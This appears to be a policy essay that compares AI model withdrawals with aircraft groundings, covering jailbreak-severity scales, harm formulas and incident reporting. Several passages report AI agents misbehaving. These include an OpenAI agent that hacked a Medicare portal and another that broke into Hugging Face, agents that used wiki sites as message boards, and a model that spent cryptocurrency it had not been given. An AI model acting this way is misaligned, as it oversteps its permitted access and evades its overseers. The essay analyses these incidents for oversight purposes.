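Under its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic would also impose limits first. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it would start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, which could also speed up detection. But Anthropic would still judge the severity of faults in its own product, and the Waymo cases show why an outside check on that judgment is useful.

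### What easy updating adds

Being able to update a product easily also makes it easy to introduce faults. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Its engineers often tested small changes separately before combining them, and in April 2025 the combination seems to have caused the trouble. Fixes can also create new problems. Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier, for example, blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

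Users may not know that anything has changed. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had too little detail in its release notes. Within six days, people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT went from the old version to the new one, then to the new one with different system instructions, and then back to the old one, all under the same name. A researcher who tested the model on Wednesday, April 23, would have had results for a version no longer in general use by the weekend.

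If a regulator tests a model before release, the result applies to a particular combination of weights, classifiers, instructions and tools, and the developer can change any of them the next day.

Aviation deals with this by controlling versions. Airlines may not install new flight-control software until a regulator, or an engineering organization it has authorized, approves the change. Each version has its own part number, so a mechanic can check whether an aircraft complies with a directive. In EASA's directive, the suspect software for one type of A320 computer is part number 3945129118, and the version airlines had to restore is 3945129117.

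Approval did not prevent the A320 fault, and rolling back the software also required paperwork. EASA's July 2026 directive, issued more than seven months after the emergency directive, clarified which computers were suspect and which could replace them. It also gave airlines seven days to amend the affected aircraft's flight manuals to match the software.

Waymo's recall reports are less exact. The flood report leaves the part number blank and identifies the defective product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". A date can serve as a version number if the company keeps a complete record of its changes. AI developers could keep such a record for hosted models, covering the classifiers and system instructions as well as the weights. Regulators would need access to it, because outsiders cannot reconstruct it from the model's answers.

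OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain the known limitations of each update. It has also said it will treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release. Announcements would help users understand why a model has started behaving differently, but would not show that anyone had retested the model.

CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards again after Anthropic added the new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's announcement of the biology update in August mentions advice from outside experts and the company's own checks, but no government test. That update loosened the safeguards, which was a stronger reason to retest the model than a change that only blocked more requests.

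Requiring approval before every change would also be dangerous because it would delay urgent fixes. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy problem on a Sunday night by rewriting the system instructions, and waiting for permission would have left users with the worse version for longer. Aviation regulators similarly issue emergency directives first and invite comments later. For AI models, a sensible rule would let developers tighten safeguards immediately and report the change afterward, but require them to test the model again before loosening them.

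## General-purpose use and the cost of withdrawal

An airliner's only job is to transport people, and a fault that can bring it down endangers everyone on board, whatever the reason for their trip, so it makes sense to stop every flight. People use the same AI model for thousands of different jobs, such as debugging software, drafting contracts, translating letters and planning lessons, and a weakness in how it handles requests about computer security doesn't affect most of them.

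This makes it harder for a government to respond proportionately. A measure should not do more harm than it prevents, and officials should not choose a severe measure if a milder one would work. Groundings are expensive too. Airlines canceled thousands of flights while the 737 MAX was out of service, but they lost mostly seats on particular routes, which they could count. Nobody can count the losses from withdrawing a model in the same way, because even its developer sees only the requests and not what people did with the answers.

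### What people lost in June 2026

Security teams had the clearest complaint about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies were using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test defenses before attackers learned to make full use of such models. The suspension shortened that head start. Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction could split security teams, many of which include engineers who are not US citizens, and push people toward workarounds that are harder to detect.

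By June 16 nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, thought the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Other experts feared that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders already rely on. Defenders would then still lack those abilities long after the models came back.

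Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. In his own post, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Carns wrote more precisely that hospitals "were piloting" the model and companies "were testing it". A hospital trying out a three-day-old model presumably still has its usual way of doing the work, so the hospitals probably lost an opportunity rather than a service that patients depended on.

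Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was still evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order was meant to reduce risk, but it interrupted the work of one of the few outside groups able to measure that risk. The British government asked Washington for an exemption and did not get one, The Next Web reported. At the G7 summit that month, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about the risks of relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure.

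Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, is a San Jose company that sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, the company described Fable 5 as the tool "at the center of its development" and called the harm "existential".

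That is hard to accept at face value. Fable 5 had been public for just over three days, and Anthropic's older models were still running. A company asking a court to pause an order also has to show irreparable harm, which encourages strong language. Legion argued that a competitive position lost during a suspension cannot be regained, but every rival that used Fable 5 had lost access too, so only competitors who relied on other developers' models could have gained an advantage.

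After the shutdown, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for models becoming unavailable and to consider spreading their work across several, though he conceded that this could be costly and inefficient (Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*). One founder interviewed for TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* also saw the need for contingency plans.

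### GPT-4o and its users

Few people depended on Fable 5 by June 12, so its suspension probably caused less disruption than withdrawing an established model would. OpenAI's GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year when the company launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model the same day. Users protested at once. Some had built their writing or work routines around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

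OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o in 2026, announcing on January 29 that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that some subscribers had needed time to move their creative work and had preferred the model's warmth. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them petitioned and protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

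GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most tests of ability, so by that measure the users who complained about the switch in August 2025 had received an upgrade. Test scores evidently don't measure everything people value in a model. Airline passengers rarely feel a similar loss when they are moved from a Boeing to an Airbus.

The warmth that people missed was close to the sycophancy that had led OpenAI to roll back an update to the same model in April 2025. Regulators cannot always assume that a model's benefits and dangers come from different uses.

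Notice made the second removal easier to manage, though not painless. Users had two weeks to save their work and try other models, and most had already moved in the months before. In June 2026, customers had no warning. Notice is only possible when the danger is not urgent. Aviation regulators make the same distinction when they let airlines do less urgent repairs at the next scheduled maintenance.

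### AI systems that the military depends on

A week before the suspension, President Trump had addressed the danger of losing access to AI, but only for his own government. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he directed national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify one, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contracts or other means. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

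The June 12 order put American allies in the position Trump wanted to avoid. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many allied governments were using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems when the US government forced Anthropic to cut them off.

Under the memorandum, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault could switch off a hosted model for the public that evening, but would need the government's approval to do the same for military users. It might also need approval to install a stricter safety classifier, if that counts as a material modification. The military could then still be running the faulty version after everyone else had the repaired one. The memorandum does not stop the government itself from ordering a withdrawal.

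The armed forces already make this kind of decision about their aircraft, which FAA directives do not generally cover. After a V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed all eight people on board, the US military grounded its Ospreys for three months. Letting the military decide is reasonable for AI too, provided the developer must report faults promptly and the military has people who can judge them. A commander can reasonably keep using a flawed model during an operation, as long as somebody has explained the flaw.

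### When the substitute is worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years, and estimated in 2004 that about 350 extra people had died because they avoided flying. He later put the figure for the first 12 months at about 1,500.

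The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon accounted for weather, road conditions and long-term trends in a 2009 study. They estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's rate for that period, and as many as 2,300 in total. Jenny Su and colleagues, also writing in 2009, doubted that people had died because they avoided flying. They found the extra deaths mainly in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and thought stress had made people drive worse. Avoiding aircraft plausibly killed people, but the number is very uncertain.

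Grounding one type of aircraft rarely causes this problem, because most passengers fly on another certified type. But the FAA has considered substitution in other decisions. In 2005 it declined to require safety seats for children under two, who may sit on a parent's lap, because it expected the price of an extra ticket would make some families drive.

For an AI model, the question can be written as a simple test:

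change in harm avoided = u(h_m − s·h_s)

Here u is the number of uses the model would have had during the withdrawal, s is the share of those uses that move to substitutes, and h_m and h_s are the average harm per use of the model and of the substitutes, respectively. The formula takes the harm the model would cause if it stayed available, u·h_m, and subtracts the harm the substitutes would cause if it were withdrawn, s·u·h_s.

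A hypothetical model has 100 million uses and causes 3 harms per million uses. This example assumes that 90% of the uses would move to substitutes if the model were withdrawn.

| Harms per million uses of the substitute | Harms if the model stays | Harms after withdrawal | Effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 300 | 225 | Avoids 75 |
| 3.33 | 300 | 300 | None |
| 3.5 | 300 | 315 | Adds 15 |

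Withdrawal can reduce total harm even if the substitute is somewhat more dangerous than the original, because 10% of the uses stop. In this example, withdrawal increases total harm only if the substitute causes more than 3.33 harms per million (h_m divided by s).

To estimate the lost benefits, suppose each use that stops was worth $1 to the user, and each use that moves loses 10 cents of value because the substitute is slightly worse. The 10 million uses that stop lose $10 million and the 90 million that move lose $9 million, for a total of $19 million. If the withdrawal avoids 75 harms, each one costs about $253,000 to prevent. That is a low price for preventing a death, which the US Department of Transportation values at more than $13 million, but a high price for preventing a stolen password.

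Some evidence on real substitutes has appeared since the suspension. In July, after Anthropic had given Fable 5 its new classifier, the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost the attacker less than $300 to break. A Fable 5 user who moved to GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have raised less concern than one who moved to Grok.

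Open-weight models seem more likely than closed ones to help with cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by the company Scale AI that used 1,849 prompts asking for such help. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

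A refusal rate is only part of h_s, though. A weak model that always complies may do less damage than a strong one that complies occasionally, because the weak model's answers are less useful.

The averages in the formula also obscure differences in where users go. Travelers in 2001 did not choose cars because cars were dangerous, but an attacker who loses one model will look for another with weak safeguards. Ordinary users might all move to a well-protected model while the few people who cause most of the harm move to the least protected one available. It would be better to calculate the formula separately for the two groups, but it may not be possible to tell them apart.

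If a model can do something catastrophic that no substitute can, the number of people who switch hardly matters, because h_s for that harm is close to zero. The two sides in June were in effect disagreeing about whether substitutes could do the same harm. Anthropic's tests of weaker models implied that h_s was about equal to h_m, so a withdrawal would achieve little. Officials were thinking of abilities that only a model like Mythos 5 had.

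Repeated withdrawals could also change which models people choose first. Rasser argues that each unpredictable pause gives companies and governments another reason to adopt cheaper Chinese models, whereas they can plan for a review scheduled before release. Companies that keep a spare model, as Hengesbaugh recommends, lose less when their main model is withdrawn, but more of their uses continue on the spare, which raises s.

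### Severity measured against other models

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), builds the comparison with substitutes into the rating. In its draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
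- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level for reasons the scores miss, such as a flaw that will take a long time to fix, but cannot lower it. Capability gain matters most. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops there and the level is CJS-0.

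Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a very widely used piece of software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would treat that as a serious jailbreak. It would rate the same finding today CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

The same comparison determines what Fable 5 will do for its users. Anthropic tries to block it from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It considers the rest low-risk to find, although its classifiers still block many such requests as a precaution. As competitors improve, more requests will count as low-risk, even if Fable 5 does not change.

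This approach is spreading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modeled on the standard scale for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira (2026)). The system grades jailbreaks by the capability gained, their scope and how easily people can use them. Developers benefit from low ratings, so it matters who assigns them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the government to assess the severity of new jailbreaks itself and respond accordingly (CNAS (2026)).

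Aviation regulators do not normally judge an unsafe condition this way. The FAA's two-part test involves no comparison with other designs. A cracked engine mount on an MD-11 would be no less unsafe if a rival's engine mounts also cracked. When the FAA estimated in December 2018 how many more 737 MAX aircraft might crash, it did not subtract the crashes passengers might have had on other airliners.

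Aviation safety standards are also partly relative, but they work differently. The FAA certifies an aircraft as safe for its category, so it expects more of an airliner than of a small private aircraft. It also considers practical matters, such as the supply of parts, when it sets airlines' deadlines for repairs. Safety standards tend to rise as technology improves. For example, once collision-warning systems were available, the FAA made airlines install them on aircraft that had flown for years without them. Progress elsewhere has the opposite effect on the CJS scale, where a jailbreak becomes less severe when more models can do the same thing.

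That is sensible for deciding whether one developer should withdraw one model, but misleading as a measure of danger. If ten models can all help an attacker in the same way, each jailbreak could score CJS-0 even though the attacker is better off than before any of them existed. A government with authority over all ten could withdraw the ability from all of them at once, which would leave users with fewer substitutes and make s much smaller. The FAA did something similar in 2025 when it extended the MD-11 grounding to the MD-10 and DC-10. Open-weight models limit how far such an order could go for AI.

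Regulators would do better to record what the fault lets people do separately from how much of that they could do anyway. The first finding would stay the same until the developer repaired the model. The second would help officials choose a remedy, and they could revise that finding as other models changed.

### Limits by use and by user

Aviation regulators often restrict what an aircraft may do without grounding it. In April 2018, after airlines found that compressor blades in some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787 were cracking early, the FAA reduced how far the affected aircraft could be from a suitable airport, from as much as 330 minutes of flying time on one engine to 140. Airlines had to change some long ocean routes but could still use the aircraft on most other routes.

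Limiting particular uses could be much more valuable for a general-purpose model. Suppose all 300 harms in the earlier example come from one kind of request, which makes up 5% of uses. If the developer blocks only those requests, and the same shares move or stop, it still avoids 75 harms, but the lost benefits fall from $19 million to $950,000. Preventing each harm then costs about $13,000 instead of $253,000. The 5% is again illustrative, but it is close to the real figure for Fable 5, whose classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

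The calculation assumes that the classifier recognizes every dangerous request and allows all others, but no classifier does this perfectly. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from those it always prohibits, such as writing ransomware, to harmless ones, such as debugging and analyzing logs. It does not intend to block harmless requests but acknowledges that some will be blocked by mistake.

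Those mistakes can be especially harmful for security teams. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's threat research group, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper defenders while they are responding to an attack, and that their adversaries face no such constraints. A limit that barely affects the average user can therefore seriously hinder a hospital's security team when somebody breaks into its network.

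Some work falls between the two extremes and is dangerous or valuable depending on who does it. Professional testers break into systems with the owner's permission, using the same skills as criminals. Anthropic expects to block requests for help with this work in Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

Aviation regulators have long restricted who may fly certain aircraft. The Mitsubishi MU-2, a fast twin-engine turboprop, was hard to fly safely without training on it. After a series of fatal crashes, some people wanted it grounded. The FAA reviewed the aircraft and in 2008 required all its pilots to complete special training instead. The accident rate then fell sharply.

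The MU-2 rule worked because pilots have licenses and training records, and almost all of them want to land safely. A company that offers an AI model has to distinguish defenders from people pretending to be defenders. In his second letter, Lutnick did this for Mythos 5 by listing approved American organizations. A list is easy to enforce, but it favors large institutions that officials already know. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software would struggle to get onto one, and so would a British hospital. Attackers can also steal an approved user's account.

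The special flight permit, which lets a grounded aircraft fly empty to a repair base, is a third precedent. The FAA also issues these permits for flights that an aircraft can complete safely for other purposes, such as avoiding an approaching storm, and can attach conditions. An order to withdraw an AI model could include similar exceptions from the start, for outside evaluators as well as the developer's engineers. If the June 12 order had included them, Britain's AI Security Institute could have kept testing.

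Essential users might get a few days to switch to something else, much as the FAA let 737 MAX aircraft already in the air finish their flights. This exception would be safe for a hospital that uses the model to read scans if the danger comes from anonymous members of the public, but not if the fault affects how the model reads scans.

Whether limits can replace a full withdrawal depends largely on how much of the model's work the fault affects. A weakness confined to cybersecurity calls for a limit on cybersecurity uses, if the developer can enforce one. But if a model had learned to conceal its own mistakes, restricting it to approved uses or users would not help, because everyone relies on its honesty, whether they are debugging software or translating a letter. The case for withdrawing that model would be nearly as strong as the case for grounding an airliner.

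## Harms without crashes and how they are detected

An airliner crash is sudden and visible, and investigators can usually trace it to a cause. An AI model might instead slightly harm a small fraction of several hundred million users, with none of those harmed knowing about the others. Aviation regulators often act before anybody dies, whereas a regulator that could act only after crashes would be useless against such harm.

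### Warnings before a crash

In January 2013 batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s, nine days apart. One caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, and the other forced an emergency landing in Japan. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the 787 on the day of the second incident, and it stayed out of passenger service for more than three months. The FAA let the 787 fly again before investigators had established why the batteries failed, so Boeing's fix was to enclose each battery in a steel box that would contain a fire.

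The FAA learns of early signs like these because companies must report them. Besides the manufacturer's 24-hour reports, US airlines must report fires, engine shutdowns, serious cracks and similar failures within about four days. They must also report any other failure that may endanger an aircraft, even if the flight ended normally. FAA engineers can then notice when a part is failing more often than it should.

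Reports of pilots' mistakes are harder to collect. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for such near misses. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days.

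### The forecast after the Lion Air crash

The FAA also forecasts how many people a known fault will kill. Its method for airliners is called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected deaths = n · p · k · r

Here n is how often the fault is likely to occur over a given period, p is the chance that it then causes a crash, and k is the number of people on board. The last term, r, adjusts for survivors and for deaths on the ground.

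On December 3, 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The forecast covered 30 years and a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The engineers assumed that nobody on board would survive a crash and that five people on the ground would die for every 100 on the aircraft. They had already allowed for the emergency directive that told crews how to respond.

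The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh about the FAA, but the forecast comes from the agency's own presentation to an internal review board.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019 and trusted pilots to cope until then. Ali Bahrami, its top safety official, told the committee's staff that the agency regards pilots as "part of the system" and counts on them to handle certain situations.

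The forecast also implies a much lower risk over a few months than over 30 years. If the 15 crashes forecast among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years were spread evenly, there would be one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying before the second crash. Together they would have completed about 230 years of service in the roughly seven months until the expected fix. At that rate, the chance of another crash in those months would have been only about 2%.

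The Ethiopian crash came after three months. The FAA's estimate was probably far too low, though the agency may just have been very unlucky. The engineers had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly when MCAS activated by mistake. Yet in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, long enough to lose the aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. If the engineers had assumed that one pilot in 10 would react wrongly, the same calculation would have given about 150 crashes, and a more than 20% chance of a crash before the fix.

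The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked good data on how pilots react in abnormal situations and had not updated its guidance on these risk assessments in over a decade, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. The inspector general had also found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, The Columbian reported.

After the Ethiopian crash, an FAA engineer estimated in a new draft analysis that the risk of deaths was 13 times the agency's standard (inspector general's account, quoted in Airlinerwatch, 2023). The engineer never finished the analysis, because detailed flight data were missing. Flying magazine reported that other FAA engineers recommended grounding the aircraft, but that senior officials chose to wait for the data.

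A forecast also has to reach the people who decide. Bahrami said he did not know the details of the December estimate, and the FAA would not tell the committee which FAA leaders had seen it. The inspector general recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to the security news site HSToday.

Aviation regulators can therefore act before a crash, though in this case they waited for a second one. They do need a known fault and some idea of how often it will cause an accident. How easily anyone could get the same information about an AI model depends on the kind of harm. The harm can be discrete, as when an AI agent breaks into a computer system on a particular night. It can be latent, as when a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has misused yet. It can also be diffuse, as when a model leaves many people slightly worse off by flattering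 them, making them dependent or responding badly to a mental health crisis.

### A break-in that took 83 days to report

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency and then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

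OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. The agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

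Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and it took until September 15 to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month, he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But he was angry about the delay, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

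The breach resembles an aircraft accident in most respects. It had a time, a place, a victim and a detailed record of what the agent did. The difference is that nobody read the record for weeks. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia. Up to 54 of those days passed before the company logged the incident, and at least 29 more passed before it emailed the agency.

A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because even an aircraft manufacturer's 24 hours start only when it determines that a failure has occurred. The definition of a reportable incident also matters. Airlines have to report failures even when nobody is hurt. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so the Medicare breach would probably not have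 qualified.

Other incidents came to light late. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Outsiders sometimes noticed first. In July an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and someone had alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Journalists also reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

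Automated checks cannot yet reliably replace people noticing problems. In one case, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model grading its work marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted by Forlini, warned that when a grader misses cheating during training, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. Aircraft inspection differs in this respect, because a mechanic who misses a crack in one aircraft does not make cracks more likely in others.

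The Australian government had nothing to withdraw, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The closest aviation rule requires pilots to make test flights over open water or sparsely populated areas with little air traffic. OpenAI has since done something similar by blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

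In another incident, on June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family completed a task by spending money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, which its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. Outside researchers had been testing the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so people were probably using a closely related public model for weeks before OpenAI knew. The incident was a good reason to check whether the public version would do the same, though it does not prove that it would have.

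### Dangers nobody has exploited yet

Most of the argument over Fable 5 in June was about latent harm, since nobody had publicly shown that an attacker had used the model.

Aircraft engineers are used to latent faults. A fatigue crack may grow for years before anything breaks, but engineers know roughly how fast cracks grow, so they can schedule inspections and estimate n and p in the FAA's formula. For a dangerous ability in an AI model, testers can measure how often a jailbreak works, which is part of p. But n depends on how many people will try it, and the number of victims depends on what those people choose to attack. Past failure rates are little help in estimating either, particularly when the ability is new.

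A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If an event has not happened in N independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in N, with 95% confidence. A model that has handled a million sessions without a serious misuse could still have a rate of about three per million, or 300 in the next 100 million sessions. That rate might be tolerable if each misuse meant a stolen password, but not if one of them could shut down a power grid.

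The best evidence about latent harm comes from testing the model directly and from incidents that show what it can do. In the Medicare breach, an agent sent to look up medical spending found and exploited a security flaw in a government server. This was a small discrete harm and also a warning of a larger latent one. A regulator could act on such evidence before anyone misuses the ability. But the decision would depend on judgment about attackers much more than the FAA's estimate depended on judgment about pilots, and even the FAA's estimate was badly wrong.

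### Distress among hundreds of millions of users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users (roughly 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The head counts are calculated from the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, and the groups may overlap.

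These estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted were surely in distress before they opened it, and some may have felt better afterward. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the conditions are rare. Among 100,000 users, 0.07% is 70 people. A detector that found all 70 but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or about 14 for every real case.

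Experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. OpenAI asked clinicians to rate the model's responses in such conversations, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. By OpenAI's measure, an update to its model reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%.

Individual cases can be documented in great detail. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August and based much of their complaint on his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility. Chat logs resemble a flight recorder in that they preserve every word the model wrote. But the logs can't be used to determine what the person would have done without the model, a question that plane crash investigators hardly ever face.

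OpenAI has also looked for subtler problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the code it supplied erased entire rows without warning. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. The judges also found faults that the users appeared to have missed.

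Searches like this are the closest thing AI has to airlines' reports of cracked parts, and OpenAI can run them across millions of conversations. But the judges read only conversations that users allow OpenAI to use for improving its models, and they detect bad answers but not what happens to the person afterward. A user who stops sleeping, quits a job or goes to the hospital may never mention it to ChatGPT. A flattering model is especially hard to catch by looking for worsening moods, because flattery tends to make people feel better at first.

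### How large a rise anyone could detect

Suppose 10 million people use a model, and 1,000 of them would normally have a psychiatric emergency in a year. If a new version raises that number by 5%, it adds 50 emergencies.

The count would vary from year to year even without the new version. If the emergencies are independent, the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is about the square root of the expected number. Here that is about 32, so the extra 50 cases amount to 1.6 standard deviations. A regulator that investigated whenever the count was at least two standard deviations above the expected number would notice this rise only about a third of the time.

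With 100 million users, the same 5% increase adds 500 emergencies to an expected 10,000. The standard deviation is 100, so the increase is 5 standard deviations and very hard to miss. A larger user base makes small effects easier to detect, but only if someone knows what the count would have been without the new version.

| Comparison | Normally expected | Added by a 5% rise | Standard deviation | Size of the signal |
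|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, baseline known | 1,000 | 50 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 100 million users, baseline known | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| 100 million users, compared with the year before | 10,000 | 500 | 141 | 3.5 |
| 100 million users, half chosen at random to get the new version | 5,000 in each half | 250 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 500 million users for five days, baseline known | 685 | 34 | 26 | 1.3 |

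The last row roughly describes the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. Even with 500 million users, a 5% rise in emergencies would probably have gone unnoticed, because the update was in use for only a few days. Developers who change their models every few weeks may never leave one version in place long enough for anyone to measure a small effect on health.

In practice nobody knows the baseline exactly. US suicides rose by about 5% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If a similar rise had coincided with the release of a new model, someone relying on a simple count could have attributed all of it to the model. A large user base doesn't help, because it makes a wrong estimate of the model's effect look as certain as a correct one.

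Comparing users with non-users is no more reliable. People may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, so its heaviest users could be worse off than everyone else even if it helped them. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something other than the model affects both who uses it and what happens to them. Age, illness, unemployment and the time of year can all have this effect.

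In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation for four weeks. Participants who chose to spend more time using it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But because the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have made them use it more.

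Crashes are usually easier to notice than diffuse harm. A new airliner design is expected to have close to zero crashes in its first two years, so two similar accidents within five months stand out at once. Diffuse harm is hard to see because it adds to illnesses and misfortunes that are already common.

### What stood in for a crash in the case of Vioxx

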